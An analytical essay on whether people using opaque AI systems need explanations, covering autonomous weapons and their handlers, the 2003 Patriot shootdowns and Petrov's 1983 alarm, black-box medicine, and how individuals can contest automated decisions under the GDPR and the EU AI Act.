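An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many such weapons are decades old and contain no AI. Some missiles home in on the radio signals of radar stations, and some ships' guns identify threats mainly by the speed and heading of approaching objects. Wood argues that a soldier who knows when such a weapon will work can use it ethically and legally without being able to explain its choices. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the soldier's mental model must match the weapon's error boundary.

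Even this seems too strict a requirement for a machine that explores unknown places. Wood discusses an example from a United Nations report, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what it will find. The same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. Wood therefore asks only for conditional predictions, such as what the drone will do if it reaches a blocked passage.

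Conditional predictions are useful only if the operator recognises which conditions matter. In the tank story, a crew that had used the network only in weather like that in its training photographs would not have known that sunshine mattered.

Wood accepts that no training can cover every angle, environment and type of weather, so an AI weapon can always surprise people. Wood therefore recommends that developers test it in as many situations as possible, and that its human partner learn to recognise when it may become unpredictable. The partner can do this only if the situations that look unusual to a person are also unusual for the machine. It would help more if engineers worked out which conditions affected the system and gave the crew a simple limit, such as "do not use in sunshine". The crew could then manage with prediction alone, but only because the engineers had found the reason for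 the system's behaviour.

### What crews can learn in training

Wood prefers the term "handlers" to "users" for the people who work with these weapons. Each handler would be responsible for one system, or a small group of linked systems, and would ideally train alongside it. Wood argues that fighter pilots and tank crews come to understand their machines by working inside them, in ways no textbook can teach. The airline pilots who knew after 18 months when to expect trouble are evidence that people can gain this kind of understanding, at least if they use a system constantly.

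Handlers may never see the failures that matter most. Even at a 1% error rate, more than a third of handlers would see no error in their first 100 cases, and an air defence crew may never fire at a real enemy. Handlers can learn about some faults in training instead. Wood expects responsible developers to search hard for problems, and trainers can stage the problems developers find, but they can't stage failures that no one has found or imagined.

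Enemies try to make military systems fail, a problem that is usually less severe in hospitals and banks. A weapon that recognises tanks by their shape and engine heat is easier for its operator to predict, but an enemy who discovers this pattern can build heated decoys or hide the heat of real tanks. A failure that was rare in testing may then happen every day, because the enemy will repeat whatever works. Wood does not directly address this problem. An explanation might not help much either, since a heat map highlighting a decoy's gun barrel would look like a good reason to fire. A scout's report that the tank was a decoy would be more useful.

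The number of handlers needed is also a problem. Wood notes that the United States had announced plans to begin using thousands of new autonomous systems within two years. If each system or small group of systems needs a dedicated person who knows its quirks, the armed forces will need a great many handlers. If they buy the weapons without training the handlers, the argument for doing without explanations is much weaker.

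### Dogs and their handlers

Wood compares an opaque AI weapon to a combat assault dog. A handler may not know why the dog does something, but extensive training makes it generally predictable. The dog can still act unexpectedly, and the handler must recognise when this is likely. The handler also learns about *predictable misbehaviour*, the things that particular dog will reliably do wrong.

An animal psychologist may be able to explain what drives dogs and still be worse than a dog's handler at predicting what that dog will do. Understanding an explanation can also require experience. Wood gives the example of a pet dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when he knows there is food nearby, and his owner must then put him on the leash in case the food is poisonous. Telling a stranger this would not help much, because the stranger would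 not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

The comparison with animals holds well on that point. A radiologist who reads that software "sometimes over-marks dense tissue" also needs to have seen what it normally marks. The comparison also shows that opacity alone does not make an agent unsafe to work with, since people have relied on animals for thousands of years.

Wood acknowledges many differences between dogs and machines but considers the similarities more important here. But some of the differences directly affect how well people can predict them. Buddy's owner sees him sniff every day and usually finds out within a minute whether there was food. A missile crew has far less practice with real targets. Dogs and people also have much in common as animals, so people can understand a dog's interest in food or fear of a loud noise. The StarCraft players had no similar basis for predicting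 that an AI would stop attacking when they had an odd number of soldiers.

Unlike a dog, a weapon can also change overnight when its software is updated. A fault in its program affects every weapon that runs it, whereas a dog's bad habit affects only that dog. But shared software also lets a crew in one country learn from a failure in another, provided that someone reports it and the versions match.

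### Who the explanations are for

Wood values explanations before and after a mission, when engineers have time to study them and can change the system if they find a fault, but doubts their use in combat. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. Explaining its decisions in advance would not solve this, because a list of everything that might affect those decisions would be either too long to use or incomplete.

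When a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, an explanation could in principle help. But a soldier may have only seconds to read it, and an explanation detailed enough to reveal a hidden fault might take an engineer's training to understand. An explanation can also look sensible and still be useless. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which heat maps showed why an image classifier might see a photograph of a dog as a Siberian husky or as a transverse flute. The two maps were nearly identical, so the husky map gave no reason to trust it, but a person shown only that map would have had no reason to doubt it either.

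Wood also worries that commanders may assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another, or treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a weapon fit for use. They might then spend less on the training that matters. This is plausible, but Wood gives no evidence that explanations have had this effect on any armed force. There is better evidence that explanations give individuals false assurance, since several experiments found that written reasoning made people accept more of an AI's wrong answers.

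Explanations can still help operators outside combat. Wood grants that knowing why a weapon chooses certain targets might help soldiers learn its limits faster. Soldiers could study explanations in training, where they have time to ask questions and compare the explanations with what the weapon did, and then apply those lessons in combat. The husky example is evidence only against poor explanations.

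The paper's main historical case does not test explanations either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a US cruiser with an advanced combat system called Aegis, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood blames failures of teamwork between people and machines and between military units, and argues that better communication would have prevented the shootdown. The official US investigation supports the emphasis on teamwork, since it found that Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew might have corrected that mistake if they had checked Aegis's altitude reading, but an explanation of how Aegis worked would not have corrected it.

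### Owing someone a reason

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a farmer's truck and kills the driver. The commander tells an inquiry that the weapon had been right in 99 of 100 similar attacks. That record is evidence that using the weapon was a reasonable risk, but it does not explain why this truck was mistaken for a military vehicle. Someone responsible for a death may owe that explanation even if she predicted the weapon's behaviour as well as anyone could.

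Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold the handlers of military animals responsible for mistakes, despite a gap in the law, and takes a similar view of AI weapons. That settles who is responsible for the attack, but not what reasons she can give for it. A stronger reply is that she owes reasons for her own decision, not for the software's. She could cite a scout's report or an intercepted radio message about the truck, just as a doctor can cite a fever without knowing what raised a sepsis score. But if the weapon's output was her only evidence, the only reason she can give for trusting it is its track record.

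Outsiders may be unable to check even the record. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds a system that is already opaque. Neither the driver's family nor a court can inspect a handler's confidence, however well founded it is.

### What the Red Cross and the Pentagon require

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants weapons to be both predictable and explainable. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target (ICRC 2021, 2026), and the ICRC (2021) warned that this makes the weapon's effects difficult to anticipate and limit. *Grounded Curiosity's Operationalising human control* explains that the law requires soldiers to limit the effects of their weapons, which they can do only if they can reasonably predict how those weapons will function.

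By August 2026, governments had draft elements of a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges them to keep a ban on using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also defends requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability, and testing in realistic and variable conditions. It does not specify who must be able to understand the explanation, so it is unclear whether a weapon that only its engineers could explain would qualify. The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it seeks bans on two categories, one of which is unpredictable weapons. The working paper also calls for a ban on weapons that target people.

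The US position is closer to Wood's. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The phrase "explainable by" means that these personnel must be able to give the explanation, but the weapon need not produce one for every attack. The directive does not say that every operator counts as relevant personnel.

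The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. They must also periodically review their training and doctrine to ensure that operators and commanders understand the system's limits, including how an enemy might affect it.

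The directive also addresses some objections to relying on prediction. It requires tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. They need new approval if their algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change too much. Officials can request a waiver when the military need is urgent.

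Requirements for how much an operator must understand remain vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them or saying who decides. *Through a Glass, Darkly* also finds no clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand the AI systems they use.

These US rules may since have changed. According to *CSIS's Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, particularly one that shortened testing or limited human judgment. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. Congress was considering its own rules that summer. *Arms Control Association's U.S. Senate Panel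 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills, though it was uncertain whether the draft would pass.

### Reliable but opaque medicine

Doctors have long used treatments without understanding why they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone discovered how it worked. Theories about causes have also misled doctors. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that something works can matter more than explaining how. An opaque diagnostic tool can therefore be acceptable, but only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

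*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on patient records that learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated these patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it could have withheld the care that had kept such patients alive.

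The model might have passed a test on more records from the same hospitals, because those patients had received the same care. London could correctly answer that such a test did not cover the proposed use, because predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But someone had to notice the difference, and researchers did so because they could read the model's rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern. As with the tanks, the people who needed the reason were those checking the system before use.

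Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma make a more limited claim in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if there is good evidence that the process producing it is reliable. Such evidence includes technical tests, checks of whether results hold up when conditions vary, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. But being justified in believing a result is not enough to justify acting on it. For example, a system may reliably predict that surgery would prolong a patient's life, but she may still prefer fewer months at home.

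Critics question both parts of this position. In a commentary on the paper, Thomas Grote (2021) argues that trustworthy medical systems need to indicate when a prediction is uncertain. A doctor cannot tell from a good average record whether today's patient is unlike those in the tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch object that doctors and patients are supposed to decide together using shared information, which is difficult if the doctor cannot say why the system recommends a treatment.

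Aspirin is a partial answer to Bjerring and Busch, because a doctor can tell a patient how well a treatment works, what its risks are and that nobody fully knows why it works. But each tablet contains the same drug, while a model may make different recommendations for two patients who look alike. A patient cannot learn from average success rates why she received a different recommendation. She can at least ask for a second opinion or refuse, but the people an autonomous weapon attacks cannot, so the medical argument needs further support before it can be applied to weapons.

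### The Patriot crews in 2003

Early in the Iraq war, on March 23, 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The aircraft's automatic signal identifying it as friendly was not working. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system again reported a missile that was not there.

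The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The criteria for classifying an object as a missile were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which limited its contact with other units. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

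This supports Wood's claim that crews must know when a system fails, but it also shows that training can teach them to trust the system even then. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, reports that tests before the war had revealed problems with how it classified aircraft. Yet the crews still lacked a practical sense of when to doubt the display.

Such doubt was harder to learn because misidentifications were rare. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Patriot units faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and detected all nine real ones, about four of its 13 alarms, or nearly a third, would have been false. A crew could have watched the system correctly identify thousands of friendly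 aircraft and still have had good reason to doubt its next alarm.

An explanation might have helped with the Tornado. People had written the Patriot's classification rules, so the display could have shown which rules the aircraft had met. If the crew had seen that these covered only speed, height and direction, they might have realised that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could meet them too. But they would have had to work this out within the minute. Better communications could have given them evidence from outside the battery, which they would not have had to interpret in the same way.

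The published evidence does not establish which change would have saved the aircraft. The British board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the identification signal was missing, but could not be certain. The Defense Science Board released only a short summary of its findings, which recommended more operator involvement and changes to software, displays and training.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

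On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov later recalled that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators eventually traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

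Petrov did not know about the sunlight, so he could not have explained the warning or predicted this particular failure. In interviews, he gave other reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Staff who checked the satellite images could not see any missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch.

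Petrov relied mainly on his knowledge of nuclear strategy and on separate evidence, and only partly on his knowledge of the system. This is consistent with Wood's argument, since knowing that a new system may fail is part of knowing when to rely on it. But knowing the satellites well would not have helped Petrov judge how many missiles to expect. An explanation that described five bright flashes above an American missile base might even have made the warning more convincing.

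Petrov's case is weaker evidence of good judgment than its fame suggests. Most of the details come from his own accounts years later, and he said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had begun with a small strike. Passing on the warning also might not have led to war, because he could not launch missiles himself and his superiors would have looked for confirmation.

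Waiting was also less risky for Petrov than it would have been for the Patriot crew. Ground radar would show within minutes whether missiles were coming, and his superiors could still respond then. The crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide, and the missile on their display seemed to be heading for them.

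## What it takes to contest an output

Petrov could act on his doubts himself, because deciding what to report was his job. A caseworker whose software refuses someone a benefit may need a manager's approval to pay it anyway, and the applicant can't approve her own claim. Both must persuade someone else that the output is wrong. *Contestation* is a challenge that gives reasons and can lead to a change in the output or decision.

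The breast radiologists who dismissed marks on mammograms did not have to give a reason for overriding the software, and it went on marking the next patient's images in the same way. According to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), operators commonly settle a disagreement with an automated system by ignoring it and using their own judgment, though this may be impossible when the system has the authority to decide. Ignoring the system also helps only in the case at hand. If a database has mixed up two people with the same name, a caseworker who ignores the result without reporting the error helps one applicant, but the next caseworker will find the same wrong record.

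People can contest a decision through an *appeal*, which is a formal request to a body that can change the decision, or through other channels, such as a phone call to the caseworker. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 experts on the design and regulation of AI, distinguishes courts from other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. A claimants' group that collects 200 refusals, for example, may find a pattern that no single applicant could see.

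*Recourse* means changing one's circumstances to get a different result next time. A bank that tells an applicant to pay off her credit card is offering recourse. If she has already paid it off and the bank overlooked the payment, she needs to contest the decision instead. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas contestation sets the two sides against each other. An organization may lose trust or face legal claims if its error is exposed, so it has a reason not to help.

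Operators and decision subjects have different advantages and obstacles when they contest an output. An operator can usually see the file, knows something about how the system tends to behave and can ask colleagues, but she may worry about her job. A decision subject knows her own life best and has the most to lose, but she may have only a letter and may not know that software was involved. Her challenge may also go to the operator who accepted the output.

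### Five grounds for a challenge

People can object to an output on several grounds, and most of them do not depend on how the model works.

| Ground | Evidence that would show it | Is the model's reasoning needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The stored record and a document that contradicts it | No |
| Missing fact | Proof of the fact and a list of the inputs | No |
| Use outside the intended purpose | The manual and a description of the actual use | No |
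| Unequal treatment of similar cases | Results for comparable people, or reruns with one detail changed | No, but someone must give access to the results or the system |
| Unacceptable rule | The rule itself, or reruns that reveal its effect | Often, if the system learned the rule from data |

A doctor could object to using Sepsis Watch in intensive care by pointing to the warning on its information sheet, without knowing anything about the neural network.

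Unequal treatment is harder to show, because two cases that look alike may differ in a way that matters. A bank can lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with the same income, since the younger one cannot legally sign the contract.

A person can object to a rule even if the software applied it correctly. But the rule is hard to find when no person wrote it. For example, a patient with asthma could not have told from her own result that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Rerunning her case without the asthma would have revealed this.

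### Errors somewhere nearby

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the most common explanation methods give people very little help in contesting decisions, although designers of such methods often say that explanations do help. The paper also defines what would help.

They judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it lends when the probability of repayment is above some threshold τ, and accepts that some borrowers will default. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let x be her true details and x̃ the details in the bank's file. Let p be the true probability of repayment for people with given details, and p̂ the model's estimate of it. Then there are three decisions to compare:

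- The decision the bank would make if it knew the future: d* = y
- The decision her true details justify: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise
- The decision the bank makes: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

An applicant has the strongest case if d̂(x̃) differs from d*, because the bank has refused someone who would have repaid, but she can rarely prove in advance that she would repay. She also has a good case if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x), because the bank has misjudged the evidence it meant to use.

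Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations establish neither. Suppose the bank refuses a woman who earns €30,000 and tells her that it would have approved her at €30,100. She may reasonably think that €100 should make no difference. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval.

A method called LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around one case and gives each input a weight. For a loan applicant, the weights might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, although most people would expect the opposite. If most people are right, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case. But if the estimate for her is 40% and should be 45%, and the bank requires 70%, she still doesn't get the loan. Another method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost always determine the model's answer for similar cases, such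 as "temporary contract and under 25". The applicant may believe that her high salary should outweigh both. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict, too, reveals at most a wrong decision about someone similar to her.

All of this assumes that her intuition is correct, which it may not be. For example, people with very high incomes can be irregularly self-employed and so less likely to repay. And since most models make errors on some cases similar to any given one, finding such an error is little reason to reverse a particular decision.

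### Three kinds of evidence that do better

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

The most technical is *predictive multiplicity*, disagreement among models that are equally good. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Other choices would have produced a model just as accurate overall that gave some people a different answer. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and, for one applicant, 70 refuse and 30 approve. If her details justify a loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If they don't, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

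P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

Disagreement among the models is a good reason to review the applicant's case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because most of the models also refused her. Agreement among all 100 wouldn't prove much either, since they could all be using the same wrong record. The applicant also can't produce this evidence herself, because the bank has to train the extra models and report their results.

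*Incorrect feature values* are errors in the details the system used. If the applicant can prove her true details, and the same model approves her with those details, the bank can defend its refusal only by questioning its own model. To check whether the corrections change the decision, she must be able to see her record and rerun the model with the corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *what-if access*.

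*Overruling evidence* is a relevant fact that the system never considered. If software flags a student's answer as cheating, she might produce her early drafts and handwritten notes. Such answers may usually indicate cheating, but the drafts show that she wrote hers herself. The paper proves that considering more evidence never increases wrong decisions on average, provided that the decision maker weighs all of it perfectly. Real reviewers don't weigh evidence perfectly, and they may count a fact twice unless they have a list of the system's inputs.

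### What a counterfactual can expose

Huang and Grote focus on counterfactual explanations and are somewhat more hopeful about them. They distinguish evidence strong enough to make an organization review a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it, and they require only the first.

Counterfactuals can meet that standard when the complaint is discrimination. An applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were white needs little else to demand a review. Often, though, a counterfactual is not enough. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skilled service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that the illness did not affect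 his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant might not.

The applicant must also receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With n yes-or-no characteristics that an employer must not use, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or three for two characteristics and 31 for five. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can tell her that a PhD would have got her an interview, which may be true but gives her no grounds to contest the rejection.

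Counterfactuals are less useful when a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. In another of their examples, software predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which assumption to challenge, but only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

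A counterfactual is an indirect way to find a plain error in the data. For example, a bank might refuse a woman a mortgage because its file overstates her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she can work out that hers is already lower. A counterfactual about some other factor would leave the error hidden. Huang and Grote recommend showing her the record instead and asking whether it is right.

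The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision and deliberately leave discrimination aside, while Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing one and find counterfactuals most useful in cases of discrimination. Both want people to be able to put their own questions to the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information from it. They would also provide caseworkers to help people choose their questions, which would be expensive. Neither paper tests its proposals on real applicants.

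### A benefit refused over a wrong income record

Suppose Lena applies for a housing benefit. Software estimates how likely each household is to fall behind on the rent, and the housing authority pays when the estimate is above 60%. Lena earns €1,600 a month. Last month her employer paid two months' wages at once, so the authority's database shows a monthly income of €3,200. The software estimates her risk at 35%, so the authority refuses her application.

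An explanation could easily make this worse. If the authority tells Lena that income was the most important factor, that is true of the model and sounds sensible, since people with higher incomes need less help. Neither she nor the caseworker would see a problem unless the explanation included the income figure. A counterfactual, such as that she would have qualified with an income below €2,000, might reveal the error because she already earns less than that. It would be absurd as advice on recourse for the same reason.

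The record itself is much more useful. If the authority's letter lists the income it used, Lena can send her payslips. The caseworker then corrects the figure and reruns the same version of the software. If the estimate is now 72%, the error changed the outcome, and the authority has no remaining reason to refuse. If it is 55%, the authority must still correct the record, but Lena needs another ground for her challenge. She might have a letter from her landlord announcing a rent increase that the software did not take into account.

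Nobody in this example needs to know why the model weighs income as it does. The caseworker should also check whether other people with the same employer have the same error, which Lena would not think to do.

A similar problem arose in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and used no machine learning. The government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits they had received. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months without work, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government demanded repayment unless people could show what they had really earned, sometimes several years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

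A better explanation of Robodebt's calculation would not have been enough for people to contest their debts. The method can be explained in one sentence, but the government required people to prove the error themselves, and many no longer had the payslips to do so.

### Staff under pressure to agree

An operator with good grounds for contesting an output also needs time to look at the case and the authority to act on what she finds. In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months using a system that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to the company documents behind the report. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process speeds up payment for routine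 care. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor who signs off at that speed hasn't checked the system's output against the file.

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups based on an interview, and the group determined what help they could get. Staff had the formal authority to change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Researchers for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate alone would not prove that staff felt pressure, since they may often have agreed with the software. The unemployed had no way to appeal against their group. Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the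 government ended it the following year.

The most serious allegations concern nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, used it for patients on private Medicare plans. In November 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, after earlier allowing 3%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The families of two patients who had died filed a lawsuit that month, alleging that the insurer used the predictions to override doctors and that employees who departed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

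In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The insurer had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

The lawsuit also alleges that the software has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. But according to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or about two for every 1,000 refusals. Patients probably appeal when their cases are strongest, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 998. It does suggest that many of the patients who appealed were right, and that the insurer's staff had not corrected the errors before the appeals.

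A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This fits the allegations, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software or from pressure on staff.

A target like the one STAT described can keep operators from overriding an error even when they know enough to spot it and have the formal right to override it. In Allegheny County, the belief that managers were counting overrides was enough to sway some hotline workers.

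### A record, and someone who must answer

Reviewers can't rerun a case if nobody kept the inputs and the version of the software. If the authority had updated its software between Lena's refusal and her complaint, a new estimate of 72% might reflect the update rather than the corrected income. A usable record would include the inputs, the software version, the output, the name of whoever made the decision and any reasons they gave. It would also protect the caseworker, who could show later why she had departed from the output.

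Contesting an output also requires someone with a duty to reply. If a caseworker reports a faulty database to a manager who has no obligation to act, the fault may go uncorrected. Schmude and colleagues discussed a similar problem with experts, using the example of the software that France's family benefits agency runs to detect fraud. The experts stressed that neither explanations nor ways to contest decisions are effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. A flagged family might prove that its score is wrong, but that wouldn't change the agency's policy on whom to investigate.

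### Data protection rights that already apply

In the European Union, much of what Lena needs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 gives her the right to obtain the data the authority holds about her, and Article 16 gives her the right to have errors in it corrected. Both rights apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organization may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If the basis is a law, as is likely for decisions about public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

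In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organizations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The more closely employees follow a score, the stronger the argument that the score is the decision. For example, if a European lender disciplined staff for departing from scores, an applicant could use that as evidence.

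In February 2025, the same court ruled in C-203/22 on what an organization must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see.

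The court connected this right to the right to contest. It required a description of what was *actually* done to the data, which excludes explanations that merely sound plausible. But the court's example is close to a counterfactual, a kind of explanation that both 2026 papers describe as inadequate by itself. If the company may choose which change to describe, the woman could receive a lawful explanation and still not learn about the error in her file.

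Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports rights to all the evidence they propose. Their argument is well supported for the stored data. The 2025 ruling partly supports what-if access, though being told about one change is not the same as asking one's own what-if questions. A right to know what 100 other models would have output is the most doubtful, since they derive it from a general duty to reduce errors.

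### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act relies more on the people who use a system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

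Awareness of automation bias offers only modest protection, since trained physicians did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on developers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 is more relevant to the Cigna and nH Predict cases because it requires overseers to have support and authority. An overseer who has one second per case, or whose manager punishes disagreement, lacks the required support or authority.

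Article 86 relies on explanations instead. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output that seriously affect someone. That person can demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 clearly applies when a human makes the final decision, but it includes no right to have the decision changed. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, insists that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc predicts that the article will have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR contains an equivalent right.

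Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late. By October, only one of these standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date.

| Rule | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
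|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 | Access to one's data and correction of errors | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, with safeguards | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for staff to develop AI literacy | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Systems that people can oversee, and overseers with training and authority | From December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits; from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
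| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | In force since August 2, 2026, but its effect is uncertain |

Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organizations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organizations now have to "support the development" of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The change relaxes the only operator training duty already in force, more than a year before the stricter duty in Article 26 takes effect.

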